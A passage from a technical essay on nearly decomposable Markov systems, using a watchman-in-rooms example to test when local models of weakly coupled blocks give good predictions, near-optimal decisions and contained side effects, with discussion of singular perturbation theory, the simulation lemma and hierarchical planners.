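Schlicht also writes that such failures are hard to learn from, because a forecaster who turns out to be wrong can always say that conditions changed and that the model would otherwise have been right. A forecaster can avoid this by stating in advance how much the links can change before the local model no longer applies. Schlicht preferred statistical methods that estimate slowly drifting coefficients to those that assume constant ones.

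### Systems without a good division into blocks

Unlike the cases so far, some systems can't be divided into blocks with only weak links between them. Simon met this problem when he applied his idea to the economy. He argued that a commodity's price depends mostly on a few other commodities and a few overall quantities, such as the average price level. Tables of material flows between industries show the corresponding blocks. But consumption, the exception mentioned earlier, has strong links to most sectors, and Simon accepted that the idea of decomposability needed modifying to allow for it.

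Even one such part can matter a lot. Suppose ten rooms open onto a corridor and no door leads directly from one room to another. At each step the watchman goes from his room to the corridor with probability 0.2, and from the corridor he enters one of the ten rooms at random. After two steps he is in a different room with probability 0.18. No choice of blocks solves the problem, because any division into two or more blocks separates at least one room from the corridor, so the coupling is at least 0.2.

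Simon called this change slight, and for some purposes it may be. An economist can add total consumer spending to a model of the wheat market, much as a model of one room could include the number of people in the corridor. But the economist then has to measure or predict that spending at every step, and a local model leaves it out. The economy may still be easy to simplify, but its parts aren't nearly independent.

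In biology, whether weak links matter early depends on how organisms reproduce. Shpak and colleagues represent a genotype as a string of n sites, each with one of two letters, and a mutation as a change of one letter. One kind of block consists of a high-fitness genotype and all those that differ from it at no more than a few sites. If such blocks are small and have similar average fitness, they can be treated as separate when the mutation rate per site is far below 1/n. Most models of sequence evolution use a rate near 1/n, at which this approximation is unlikely to be accurate.

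If genotypes are strings of 100 sites and a block includes everything within two changes of its centre, a genotype at the edge of the block has 98 possible mutations that lead out and 2 that lead back towards the centre. At a mutation rate of 0.01 per site, an average of 0.98 outward mutations occur per generation, so the links out of the block are not weak. At a rate of 0.0001, the average is about 0.01.

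The lower mutation rate makes the coupling small, but outward mutations are still 49 times as common as inward ones. If all genotypes are equally fit, only mutation moves the population within the block, so the block now settles a hundred times more slowly, which is the slow-mixing problem from the previous section. Shpak and colleagues acknowledge that low mutation rates also slow the approach to local equilibrium. Their criterion compares how much of a group's offspring stays in the group with how much leaves. Offspring identical to their parents count as staying, so nearly any grouping of this kind passes at a low enough mutation rate.

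The separation is more meaningful when fitness differs within the blocks, because selection can then bring each block to its local equilibrium even if mutations are rare. In simulations with five sites and two equally high peaks, the aggregate model's mean-square error for the long-run distribution was around 10⁻² at a mutation rate of 0.01 and 10⁻⁵ at 0.001. But a landscape with two peaks allows only two blocks, since a block without a peak would have much lower fitness than the others. Shpak and colleagues point out that such a coarse division saves little computation.

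Recombination mixes the genes of two parents and makes separation much harder. Suppose each letter is equally common at every site, parents pair at random, and a child inherits each site from either parent with equal probability. If the letter at one site defines a group, a parent's partner has the other letter half the time, and the child then inherits that letter half the time. So a quarter of the children leave that parent's group in each generation, however low the mutation rate. If three sites define the group, a child matches the parent at all three with probability (3/4)³, so 58 percent leave.

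Separation returns if recombination is rare. If one birth in a hundred involves it, the leak from a group defined by one site falls from 25 percent to 0.25 percent. Shpak and colleagues regard this as a rather trivial solution, since most offspring are then copies of their parents. They were more interested in populations whose members tend to choose similar partners, but they didn't work out that case. Genes could keep mixing within a group in such a population while few of the group's offspring leave it.

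## Planning inside one block

The systems described so far all run by themselves. The decision claim is about a planner with choices and rewards, so we now give the watchman both.

In a2 he can either make his usual round or take a short cut. The usual round has the probabilities in the original table, including the 0.02 chance of going through the one-way door to b1. The short cut takes him to a1 with probability 0.70 and keeps him in a2 with probability 0.30, so it never leads out of the room. He earns 1 for every step in a1 or anywhere in room b, and nothing in a2.

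A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state, and its *value* is the expected total reward over the planner's horizon. (A Markov chain with actions and rewards is called a *Markov decision process*.) As before, the local model of room a omits the door and adds its 0.02 to the probability of staying in a2. In that model the short cut is the better policy, because he spends 78 percent of his time in a1 with it, compared with 75 percent with the usual round. The decision claim holds for him if the short cut is also nearly the best policy in the real building.

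### One coupling for all policies

The 1961 theorem doesn't cover a planner that switches between actions, since each policy has its own transition matrix. To include such planners, from here on we redefine the coupling ε as the largest probability of leaving the block in one step, over every state in the block and every action available there. For the watchman, ε is still 0.02.

With this definition, the simple error bound of tε after t steps holds for every policy. The earlier argument with a second watchman behind locked doors still works, because the two watchmen choose the same actions as long as they have the same history. The argument uses no eigenvalues, so the first watchman may follow a different rule at each step and base his choice on the whole history.

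However, a single action can make the bound too loose to be useful. Suppose he can also prop the door open, which raises his probability of leaving to 0.38 when he is in a2. Then ε is 0.38 even if he never props it open, and the guarantee derived below is vacuous for horizons of four steps or more. We could forbid the action and get ε = 0.02 back, but then the guarantee compares his plan only with other plans that don't use it. In the heating example with room B at 26 degrees, the best plan was to open the door, so a planner forbidden to open it could count as optimal even if it burned fuel all day.

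### How much a local plan can lose

Suppose every step pays between 0 and 1, and the planner counts H steps, starting with the present one. The local model's probabilities for t steps from now are wrong by at most tε, so its expected pay for that step is also wrong by at most tε. Over the whole horizon, it can misjudge the value of a policy by at most

ε × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (H − 1)) = εH(H − 1)/2.

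(If the first pay came one step later, H + 1 would replace H − 1.)

The loss from choosing with the local model can be twice as large, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one it recommends. Let V be the true value of a policy, V̂ its value in the local model, and δ the largest possible difference between them. If π\* is the truly best policy and π̂ the best one in the local model, then

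V(π\*) ≤ V̂(π\*) + δ ≤ V̂(π̂) + δ ≤ V(π̂) + 2δ.

The middle step holds because π̂ is optimal in the local model. The locally best plan therefore loses at most εH(H − 1). With ε = 0.02, this gives the following limits.

| Horizon H | Most the planner could earn | Largest loss, εH(H − 1) | Largest loss, using 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ instead of tε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
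| 10 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| 51 | 51 | 51 | 37.7 |

At 51 steps the simple bound is empty, since no plan can lose more than everything. The sharper one lasts until step 80.

The loss can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose the reward is 0.5 per step in every cubicle of a room, and the planner can choose between two routes, each with a 0.02 chance per step of leading out for good. One leads to a room where the reward is always 1, the other to a room where it is always 0. Both routes have the same value in the local model, so the planner may well take the bad one. Its expected reward over five steps is then 2.40 instead of 2.60, and this loss of 0.20 is half the sharper bound.

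If only the final result counts, the loss grows more slowly. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) derives this result for agents that simulate the outcome of each candidate action and then score it. If the scoring is exact, the chosen candidate falls short of the best by at most 2Hε on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent can also skip the simulation and learn to predict the score directly. The loss is then at most twice the prediction error, and the bound doesn't include H. Unlike a purely local model, such a predictor has to learn from outcomes in the real system.

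According to the same paper, the agent still picks the best candidate if that candidate beats the runner-up by more than twice the error. Many local plans, including the watchman's, are therefore better than the general bound suggests.

For a single step from a2, the usual round gives him a 0.10 lower chance of reaching a1 than the short cut does. Being in a1 rather than a2 is worth about 1.11 in later pay, so he loses 0.11 in expected pay. He gains a 0.02 chance of being in b1 instead of a2, which makes up for the loss only if b1 is worth at least 5.6 more than a2. He can't earn more than 1 per step in room b, and over 22 steps or fewer the difference can't reach 5.6. So the short cut is exactly optimal for any horizon up to 22 steps, whatever room b is like inside. The general bound would allow a loss of 9.2 at 22 steps.

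With the actual room b, the short cut remains the best first choice up to 24 steps, and the usual round is better from 25 steps on. The planner can work out the figure of 22 from its own room, its list of exits and the upper limit on pay elsewhere, but it can't find the exact point of change without knowing room b.

### Discounted pay

Many planners have no fixed horizon and instead multiply the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. Their *effective horizon* is 1/(1 − γ), which is 5 steps for γ = 0.8 and 50 for γ = 0.98. If the reward at each step is at most 1, this is also the largest total discounted reward the planner could get.

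Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error, call the corresponding bound the *simulation lemma*. In terms of the coupling, a local model misjudges a policy by at most

γε/(1 − γ)².

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the effect of an error in the transition probabilities grows with the square of the effective horizon, whereas an error in the rewards is less severe. If the planner overestimates the reward in its own block by 0.01 per step, its forecast of the total reward is wrong by at most 0.01 times the effective horizon.

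As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, observe, the usual proof counts a fresh error at every step even after the errors add up to more than the whole probability. They in effect replaced tε with the sharper 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. For a model with the right pay, their bound becomes

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

With ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.8, the old bound is 0.40 and the new one is 0.37. With γ = 0.98, the effective horizon is 50 steps, equal to 1/ε, and the bounds are 49 and 24.7 out of a possible 50. The loss from choosing with the model can again be up to twice the bound, so at this horizon even the better bound leaves almost no guarantee.

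Lobel and Parr also proved that no smaller bound on the misjudgment is possible. In their example, a state gives a reward of 1 per step. In one model the process stays in that state forever, while in the other it moves with probability ε at each step to a state that gives no reward. The chance of leaving has the same effect as a lower discount factor, since both make later rewards count for less. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from this result that improvements have to come from changing what a model learns to get right, since analyzing the same error more closely can't provide them.

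### A large prize outside the block

The limit of 1 on the reward per step must also hold outside the block. If rewards anywhere can range from 0 to M, an error of tε in the probabilities can become an error of Mtε in the expected reward, and the largest loss becomes MεH(H − 1).

Suppose the reward at b1 is now 100 instead of 1, and the watchman is in a2 with a horizon of two steps. The present step has no reward. The short cut then yields 0.70 on average, and the usual round yields 0.60 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.60. If the watchman follows the local model, he takes the short cut and loses 1.90 on average, although the model's forecast of his position after one step is right to within 2 percent. Any reward above 5 at b1 makes the usual round the better choice. So the prediction claim can hold while the decision claim fails, even at the shortest horizon that involves a forecast.

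If the planner can accept a loss of 0.5, then under the formula it can plan five steps when M = 1. When M = 100, it can plan only the present step, which requires no model. A large penalty has the same effect as a large reward, because the formula depends on the difference between the lowest and highest rewards. Weakening the coupling restores the guarantee only if ε falls by the same factor as the large reward grows.

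One way to exclude the problem is to include in the local model every variable that directly affects the planner's reward or observations. *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek, 2020) defines the local model this way. The planner also uses what it has observed locally to forecast the few outside variables that act directly on its block, instead of setting the outside links to zero.

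In one example, a rover has to reach a target on another planet. It receives a penalty whenever it fails to step forward, and a satellite can send it a route plan that makes a successful step more likely. The satellite's decisions may depend on its battery and on other rovers, but the rover only needs to predict whether a plan will arrive next, and it can do that from the history of earlier plans. If the other agents keep to fixed policies and the predictions are exact, the rover can plan as well with its local model as with a model of the whole system.

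Computing an exact forecast is usually impractical because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, so Congeduti and colleagues studied approximate forecasts learned from samples. They showed that the loss is at most 2H²R times the largest error in the local model's transition probabilities, where R is the largest absolute reward and the error is the sum of the absolute differences. If the planner ignored a leak of ε, that sum would be 2ε, and the bound would be about four times the one derived above. In their experiments, the measured error of a learned forecast correlated well with the actual loss. Collecting the training samples requires simulating the whole system, so someone must have a global model before the planner can use a local one.

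### A fast planner and a slow one

A planner confined to one block can choose well, even over long periods, with very little outside information, if a second planner supplies it. The second planner works with one aggregate per block and accounts for the slow movement between blocks.

For the watchman, the slow planner needs to know what each policy in room a achieves once the room has settled. The short cut earns 0.778 per step and keeps him in room a. The usual round earns 0.75 per step in room a and 1 in room b. Under the aggregate matrix, with its leaks of 0.005 and 0.01, he spends two thirds of his time in room a, so the slow planner expects the usual round to average 0.833 per step, more than the short cut.

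The slow planner then calculates how much more valuable it is to be in room b than in room a. A watchman in room b earns 0.25 more per step, and the difference between the rooms lasts for about 1/0.015 = 67 steps, so being in room b is worth 0.25 × 67, or about 16.7, more. The slow planner passes this number to the planner in room a, which uses it as the reward for reaching room b and can keep its local model and two-step horizon. The planner in room a then correctly chooses the usual round, worth 0.60 + 0.02 × 16.7 = 0.93, over the short cut, worth 0.70. The reward of 16.7 is well above the 5.6 at which the usual round becomes worthwhile.

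The usual round actually averages 0.837 in the long run, so the slow planner's estimate is off by less than half a percentage point. Without the number from above, the planner in room a keeps taking the short cut and earns only 0.778. Weaker links would hardly narrow the gap between 0.778 and 0.837.

Researchers had long wanted to solve large decision problems by splitting them up in similar ways. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013), a reissue of a paper from the mid-1990s, lists several attempts to divide them into weakly coupled subproblems and calls for a clear mathematical description of the problems for which these techniques guarantee good approximations with a moderate amount of computation. Control theorists had already been studying how accurate such approximations are for systems with two time scales for more than a decade.

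*Optimal control of Markov chains admitting strong and weak interactions* (Quadrat and Delebecque, 1981) is an early work on such systems. The strong interactions correspond to those inside Simon and Ando's blocks, and the weak ones to those between blocks. Quadrat and Delebecque had previously used related methods to study the management of hydropower production. Phillips and Kokotovic worked on controlling the same kind of chain at about the same time. A later paper on near-optimal control, *Near optimization of dynamic systems by decomposition and aggregation* (2000), cites Simon and Ando's 1961 article.

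A survey section called *Markov decision processes with weak and strong interaction* gives a typical theorem. It uses continuous time and writes the transition rates under an action u as

A(u)/ε + B(u).

A(u) contains only links inside the groups, and B(u) contains the rest. A small ε makes the movement inside the groups very fast, which comes to the same thing as making the links between them weak. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many actions. It also assumes that, under every policy, the process can get from any state of a group to any other without leaving it, and that it can eventually reach every state of the whole system. (A watchman who only takes the short cut never reaches room b, so strictly he falls outside the theorem. Giving the short cut an exit probability of one in a million would bring him back in and change the figures very little.)

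The slow planner then solves a *limit problem* with one equation per group. As in earlier work by Suresh Sethi and Qing Zhang, it chooses a whole rule for each group, with one action for each state in the group. It calculates a rule's cost and the rates of moving to other groups by averaging over the settled distribution that the rule produces, as in the aggregate matrix. In the original system, the fast planner looks up its current state and takes the action that the rule prescribes. The long-run average cost of this procedure exceeds the lowest possible cost by at most an amount of order ε, so when ε is small, halving it roughly halves this bound.

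Like the 1961 theorem, this result leaves open whether a given factory's ε is small enough. Its guarantee also covers only a rule derived from the limit problem, so it doesn't extend to a fast planner that chooses its own rule by minimising the cost inside its group.

### Production planning

Factories are a natural application because machines break down and recover within hours, while demand and capacity change over months. In 1983 Joseph Kimemia and Stanley Gershwin proposed an algorithm with several levels of control for factories whose machines fail at random. The survey section's example is a production line with two machines, each either working or broken. The first machine changes state much more often than the second. Management has to decide how much to spend on preventive maintenance, which reduces breakdowns.

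The line's four states form two groups, one for each state of the second machine. Within a group, only the first machine's state changes. The slow planner replaces that state with the machine's average availability under a given maintenance rule. If the first machine works 90 percent of the time, for example, the slow planner treats it as always running at 90 percent of capacity. The slow planner then needs two equations instead of four.

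The saving grows quickly with the number of machines. A line with ten fast machines and one slow one has 2,048 states but still only two groups. According to the survey section, computing effort depends largely on the number of equations, which would make the limit problem far easier. However, solving each of the two equations now requires finding the best rule for 1,024 states, so much of the work moves from the slow planner to the fast one. The actual benefit of the separation is that each group's rule can be worked out separately, given the values that the slow planner assigns to the groups.

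*Controlled Markov chains with weak and strong interactions* (Zhang, Yin and Boukas, 1997) also applies this method to manufacturing, again with a nearly optimal result.

In *Singular Control for Discounted Markov Decision Processes in a General State Space* (2011), Costa and Dufour extend the approach to discounted costs in discrete time. They allow infinitely many states and groups, and states that the process passes through only temporarily. Under technical conditions, such as costs and transition probabilities that vary continuously with the state and the action, the lowest achievable cost approaches that of the limit problem as ε goes to zero. Under some further conditions, the cost of a policy built from the limit problem approaches the same value.

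The two-level theorems assume a discount factor of 1 − βε, with β fixed, so the effective horizon is 1/(βε) and gets longer as the links between groups weaken. With β = 1, it is 50 steps at ε = 0.02 and 5,000 steps at ε = 0.0002. A planner with such a horizon always looks far enough ahead for movement between groups to matter. With a fixed discount factor, that movement would drop out of the problem as the links weakened, and a local model would be enough for each group. The theorems therefore have little bearing on a planner that has no other planner above it and whose horizon is short compared with 1/ε.

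### Freezing the slow variables

Sometimes the slow part of a system is an observable variable, such as a price or the weather, that strongly affects what the planner should do. Wang and Jiang (2023), in *Faster Approximate Dynamic Programming by Freezing Slow States*, split the state into a slow part x and a fast part y. In one step, y moves by at most some distance d and x by at most αd, where α is between 0 and 1 and ideally small. They also assume that a small change in the state causes only a small change in rewards, transitions and the best achievable value.

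Their method divides time into periods of T steps. The lower planner plans the last T − 1 steps of each period as if x stayed at its current value and nothing after the period mattered. It does this separately for every value of x. The upper planner chooses the first action of each period. It accounts for how x actually moves and looks ahead indefinitely, but it advances T steps at a time and takes the lower planner's rules as given. The lower planner holds x fixed only in its calculations. In the real system x keeps moving, and both planners observe it before they act.

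The result is a bound on the total discounted reward lost, with one term for freezing x and another for ignoring what happens after the period. The first term increases with α and the length of the period. The second remains even if α is zero and the slow variable doesn't move at all, because a lower planner that optimizes only up to step T may leave the fast variables in a bad position for the next period.

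Wang and Jiang tested the method on three problems with periods of ten steps. They compared it with a planner that averages over the slow variable when it calculates its policy and ignores that variable afterwards.

In one problem, a server handles two queues, and the cost of keeping a customer waiting changes slowly and separately for each. When the server becomes free, it should generally serve the queue with the higher cost. The planner that ignored these costs tended to serve the shorter queue. The frozen-state method found good policies with much less computing than standard methods, but its choices were poor in the tenth step of each period, because it counted no costs after that step and so its total was the same whichever queue was served.

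Another problem has two machines in an environment with 25 possible conditions. Each working machine earns 2 per step, and each repair or maintenance visit costs 1. Under the worst condition, a working machine breaks down with probability 0.7 without maintenance and 0.2 with it. Under the best, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.01. The good policies repair broken machines under every condition but maintain working ones only under the five worst. A planner that ignores the environment must treat all 25 conditions alike, so it is wrong in five if it never maintains working machines and in twenty if it always does. Wang and Jiang attribute its unstable performance to jumps between such policies.

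Freezing the environment also makes each step of the lower planner's calculation smaller. The environment can usually move to any of five conditions, and the two machines have four combinations of states, so freezing the environment reduces the number of possible next states from 20 to four. Wang and Jiang reduce the work further when the reward is nearly a sum of a slow and a fast part. They then solve the lower problem for only a few values of x and correct the results for the others, which adds some error.

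In the third problem, a company pays two large customers to reduce their electricity use and sells the reduction on the market. The slow variable is the day-ahead price. As before, the frozen-state planner did well, while the one that ignored the price soon stopped improving and made noticeably different bids.

These tests are small, and the people who designed the method also chose the problems. But they show that holding a slow variable constant is very different from leaving it out. Over ten steps, a planner can treat the environment as constant, but it has to know which of the 25 conditions the environment is in. A planner that could read only the thermometers in one room would lack the equivalent information about the rest of the building.

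In all three problems the slow variable also moves independently of the planner. Maintenance visits don't change the environment, nor do bids change the day-ahead price. Wang and Jiang's theorem allows actions to affect the slow variable if that variable moves only a little at each step, but then the upper planner accounts for the accumulated effect. The lower planner, with x frozen and its horizon ending at step T, would treat its own influence on x as zero.

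## What short-horizon plans do to the rest of the system

A planner that treats a slow variable as fixed can still move it. The containment claim is that such effects on other blocks stay small. To test this claim, we have to follow the watchman for as long as he keeps working, because his effects on room b can outlast each of his plans.

### The planner sets the leak

In the original building, the watchman leaves room a with probability 0.005 per step, because he spends only a quarter of his time in that room beside the door in a2. Now suppose he decides to stay beside the door. No matrix entry between blocks has changed, but his probability of leaving room a quadruples to 0.02 per step. His probability of leaving room b is still 0.01, so his long-run share of time in room b rises from one third to two thirds.

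The coupling ε is 0.02 in both cases. It only sets an upper limit, and the planner's rule determines where the actual leak lies between 0 and ε. Abbad and El bahja, in *Policy Improvement Algorithm for Singularly Perturbed Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, build this into the aggregate matrix by using a separate set of settled shares for each rule, as the limit problem in the previous section does. In Ando and Simon's system these shares were fixed properties of the block, whereas here the planner chooses them. (Abbad and El bahja assume that every rule keeps all the states of a block in use, so strictly the watchman would have to visit a1 now and then.)

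The increase can be much more than fourfold. In an earlier example, a room had an exit probability of 0.5 in one cubicle, where the watchman spent 1 percent of his time. That room leaks 0.005 per step, but a planner that stays in that cubicle raises the leak to 0.5. This increase could not be predicted from measurements of the leak taken before the planner arrived.

A planner can also reduce the leak. With the rewards in the previous section, the short cut scored best in the local model, and it never leads out of the room, so the planner had no effect on room b. This planner and one that leaves the room can have the same horizon and the same kind of local model, and behave differently only because the rewards inside room a differ.

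### A gain of 1 percent

Suppose the watchman now earns 1 per step in a1, 1.01 in a2 and nothing in room b. He chooses between two rules, settling in a1 or settling in a2, and he can cross safely between these two cubicles of room a in one step. The doors out of a2 and b2 both have probability ε.

If he settles in a1, he never leaves room a and earns 1 per step. Planning with the local model leads him to choose a2 instead, because the model omits the door. Under that rule, his visits last 1 + 1/ε steps on average in room a and 2 + 2/ε in room b, so he spends one third of his time in room a for every positive ε. He earns about 0.34 per step on average. The table gives the probability that he is in room b if he starts in a2 and follows this rule.

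| Coupling ε | After 5 steps | After 500 steps | After 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.5% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.002 | 1.0% | 52% | 67% |
| 0.0002 | 0.1% | 9% | 67% |

Weaker links delay the effect but do not reduce its eventual size. Containment therefore depends on how long the planner stays in use, and we can infer little about that from a five-step horizon.

A better model doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the watchman is in a2, knows the whole building and has a horizon of five steps. If he crosses to a1, he earns 1.01 now and 4 over the next four steps, or 5.01 in total. If he stays, the chances that he has left by each of those four steps are about ε, 2ε, 3ε and 4ε, so he expects

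5.05 − 10.1ε.

Within his horizon, staying in a2 is better if ε is below about 0.004. With ε = 0.02, he crosses to a1 and gets a reward of 1 per step from then on. With ε = 0.002, he stays in a2, and his long-run reward drops to 0.34 per step. He does worse with the weaker link because most of the loss from leaving falls beyond his horizon.

The planner would need a horizon of roughly 0.02/ε steps to prefer a1, or about 10 steps for ε = 0.002 and about 100 for ε = 0.0002. A larger gain from a2 would require a longer horizon.

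At ε = 0.002, the prediction and decision claims both hold, but the containment claim fails. The local model is wrong by at most 1 percent after five steps, and neither rule would earn him more over those steps than the one the model recommends.

The loss of pay makes the failure easy to see, but the failure can occur without it. If room b also paid 1.01, he would lose nothing by settling in a2, and he would still spend two thirds of his time in room b. If his presence there bothered someone else, even an unlimited horizon would give him no reason to stay away. A longer horizon helps only if the planner's pay reflects the harm to other blocks.

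### Side effects and deliberate effects

A short horizon can, however, prevent effects on the rest of the system that require the planner to accept less reward first. If the reward is changed to 0.99 in a2 and 2 in room b, a planner that maximises long-run reward settles in a2, accepts slightly less there until it gets through the door, and averages about 1.66 per step. A fully informed planner with H = 5 settles in a2 only if ε is above about 0.004, the same threshold as before. Below that, it settles in a1 and never goes to room b.

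The best argument for confining planners to short horizons is that, if the links between blocks are weak, a planner with a short horizon has little reason to give up reward now to change something in another block much later. But it ignores distant costs for the same reason that it ignores distant gains. A short horizon therefore makes deliberate long-term effects on other blocks less likely, but it does not protect them from side effects of what the planner does for other reasons.

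### Why zero coupling is a poor guide to the long run

Control theorists studied such problems in the early 1990s as *singularly perturbed* Markov decision processes. Avrachenkov, Filar and Haviv explain the term in *Singular Perturbations of Markov Chains and Decision Processes* with an example by Paul Schweitzer. A chain has two states and switches between them with probability ε/2 at each step. For every positive ε, it spends half its time in each state in the long run, but at ε = 0 it never leaves the state it started in. A perturbation is *regular* if its effect disappears as ε goes to zero, and *singular* if an arbitrarily small ε can have a large effect.

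The average pay under the rule of settling in a2 jumps in the same way. If the watchman starts in room a, it is 1.01 at ε = 0 and about 0.34 for any small positive ε.

Building on earlier work with Tomasz Bielecki, Abbad and Filar (1991) therefore solve a different problem in *Aggregation-Disaggregation Algorithm for E2-Singularly Perturbed Limiting Average Markov Control Problems*. They work out each policy's long-run average for positive ε, then let ε go to zero and choose the policy with the highest limit. They call this limit problem "entirely different" from the one without links. For the watchman, the choice is between 1.01 and 1 in the problem without links, and between 0.34 and 1 in the limit problem. A local model sets ε to zero before the long-run average is taken, and more detail about room a can't correct that.

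*Asymptotic linear programming and policy improvement for singularly perturbed Markov decision processes* (Altman, Avrachenkov and Filar, 1999) gives algorithms that find a policy with the best long-run average for all sufficiently small ε, whatever the pattern of links between states. Settling in a1 is such a policy. A planner can use such a policy without knowing the exact strength of a weak link, but it must know where the link leads.

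With a fixed discount factor, as we saw, the difficulty disappears. The long-run average is itself a limit of discounted pay, as the discount factor approaches 1, and Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues (2016), in *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes*, show that this limit is also singular. The result therefore depends on which limit comes first. Let N be the effective horizon, and divide the discounted total by N to get an average per step. For a watchman who starts in a2 and settles there, this average is approximately

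1.01 × [1/3 + (2/3)/(1 + 1.5εN)].

| εN | Discounted average pay in a2 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.009 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.34 |

Whether a planner should avoid a2 depends only on the product of the coupling ε and the planner's effective horizon. With an effective horizon of 50 steps, it should avoid a2 at ε = 0.002 but not at ε = 0.0001, although the long-run effect on room b is the same in both cases.

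Kantawala (2025), in *Epsilon-Optimal Policies for Average-Cost Separable MDPs with Perturbations*, proves that the best policy at ε = 0 loses only an amount proportional to ε in long-run average reward once a small perturbation is added. (In this model the next state depends only on the action when ε is zero.) The proof assumes that, under every policy, the unperturbed chain can get from any state to any other, so the long-run distribution changes smoothly with ε. The watchman's building without its doors doesn't meet this assumption, so the result doesn't contradict the point above.

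The result applies to small changes in existing doors, but the constant in front of ε can be very large. If he settles in a2 and both doors have a probability of 0.02, a tiny change in the door from a2 changes his long-run share of time in room a by about 11 times as much. If both doors have a probability of 0.0002, the factor is about 1,100. The factor grows without limit as the door probabilities approach zero, so the result gives no guarantee for a model without doors.

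### Effects that add up over episodes

A planner with a horizon of five steps will usually make one plan after another. Suppose the watchman's table again gives weights for averaging temperatures, and that in every five-step episode the planner widens the temperature gap between the rooms by δ. The gap has a multiplier of 0.985 per step, or 0.927 over five steps, so it loses only about 7 percent per episode. The shifts therefore build up to

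δ × (1 + 0.927 + 0.927² + …) = δ/(1 − 0.927) ≈ 13.7δ.

The gap passes half of this level in the tenth episode. If each shift is a tenth of a degree, which the planner may treat as negligible, the rooms end up about 1.4 degrees further apart. The planner's forecasts don't show this, because each episode starts from the temperatures the previous one left, and the slow change over any five steps is small.

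With links a hundred times weaker, the gap would lose only 0.075 percent per episode, and the shifts would build up to about 1,330δ. If the planner's heater acts on the average temperature of its own room, δ stays the same, so the final gap is about a hundred times as large and takes about a hundred times as long to develop. If the shift passes through the weak links, as it does when the watchman leaves by the door, δ also falls a hundredfold and the two changes cancel. That is why his final share of time in room b doesn't depend on ε.

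The direction of the shifts also matters. If the shifts are independent and each is equally likely to be up or down, they partly cancel, and the gap typically stays within about 2.7δ of where it would otherwise be. But a planner that pursues the same goal under similar conditions will tend to push in the same direction every time.

### Several planners at once

Suppose a hundred rooms open onto one hall, each with its own planner, and each planner warms the hall by 0.01 degrees per episode. If the hall also loses 7 percent of its excess warmth per episode, one planner alone would eventually warm it by 0.14 degrees, and all hundred together would warm it by 13.7 degrees. If their effects were independent and equally likely to warm or cool the hall, the typical change would be only about 0.27 degrees. Planners that run the same program, or respond to the same prices or weather, are unlikely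 to be independent. Testing one planner by itself would not reveal the problem, even over months.

Planners can also hide each other's effects. In the earlier heating example, suppose one planner heats room A to keep it at 20 degrees and another cools room B to keep it at 18. Each hour room A loses 0.02 degrees and room B gains 0.02, and the two planners reverse these changes. The rooms still affect each other, but thermometer readings alone won't show it because both temperatures stay constant. Every week the planners together use enough energy to heat one room by about 3.4 degrees and cool the other by the same amount. A test of containment therefore has to include the work other planners do to undo an effect.

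### A cap on total leakage

The simplest way to address these problems is to limit the total leakage. Suppose the planner may use any plan that keeps the expected number of exits from room a below 0.1 over its entire working life. The probability that the watchman ever leaves is then also below 0.1. He can spend a total of five steps in a2 if the door's exit probability is 0.02 per step, or 500 if it is 0.0002.

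Applying the cap within one block requires only a list of the exits and their probabilities, as did the earlier sum of expected leaks. But someone has to keep a running total across episodes, because a limit of 0.1 per episode is not enough. Staying in a2 for five steps leads to an exit with probability 0.096, so the planner could obey the limit every time and still end up spending two thirds of his time in room b.

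With several planners, someone also has to know how many there are and how long each will run. If a hundred planners share an allowance of 0.1 and each runs for a thousand episodes, each gets 0.000001 per episode. That may rule out ordinary work, since the watchman's usual round leaks 0.005 per step and uses up the whole 0.1 in 20 steps.

The amount that leaks is also a poor measure of the consequences if the other block amplifies it, as the damp room amplified the mould. A useful cap would have to weight early leaks more heavily than late ones, and we would need to know how fast mould grows in room b to set the weights.

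### Resets between episodes

Restoring the whole system to its starting state after every episode prevents consequences from accumulating. Suppose the watchman returns to a2 every five steps. With ε = 0.002, staying in a2 earns 5.03 per episode and crossing to a1 earns 5.01. Staying in a2 is now the better rule in the long run too, because no consequence lasts longer than the planner's horizon. At ε = 0.02, a planner with a local model still makes the wrong choice, but it loses only about 3 percent of its reward instead of two thirds.

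The reset has to include the other blocks. If it restores only the temperatures in the planner's own room, any heat that has crossed the wall stays in room b. A partial reset of the gap between the rooms can be enough, but to keep the build-up at 2δ instead of 13.7δ, it must remove about 46 percent of the remaining gap after every episode.

Whoever does the reset therefore needs to know which aggregates the planner may have changed and their earlier values, and must be able to restore them. This is easy in a simulation but often impossible elsewhere. Returning the cause to its old value may also fail to undo the effect, as in the threshold example. If the planner is supposed to make lasting improvements, such as repairing a machine, a complete reset undoes those too.

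### A charge for moving the aggregates

We can penalize the planner for effects on other blocks instead of forbidding them. The slow planner in the previous section did the reverse when it rewarded the planner in room a for reaching room b. Abbad and El bahja's algorithm repeats that procedure. It starts from an arbitrary rule for every block, recalculates the value of being in each block whenever the rules improve, and reaches an optimal policy for the limit problem after finitely many rounds. Like the two-level theorems, it assumes a discount rate proportional to ε, but we can use the same steps for the watchman's long-run average.

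Suppose ε = 0.002 and he starts by settling in a2. Under this rule, being in room a is worth about 337 more than being in room b. Each step in a2 carries a 0.002 chance of losing that amount, so the expected loss is 0.67 per step. That far exceeds the 0.01 he gains there, so he switches to a1. Under the new rule, he loses 1,002 if he exits, the pay he would miss during an average stay in room b. The expected loss rises to about 2 per step, so he stays with a1.

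The charge per step hardly depends on ε, because weaker links make an exit less likely but also make the average stay in room b longer. A planner with a horizon of five steps can therefore make the right choice at any ε if it counts the charge.

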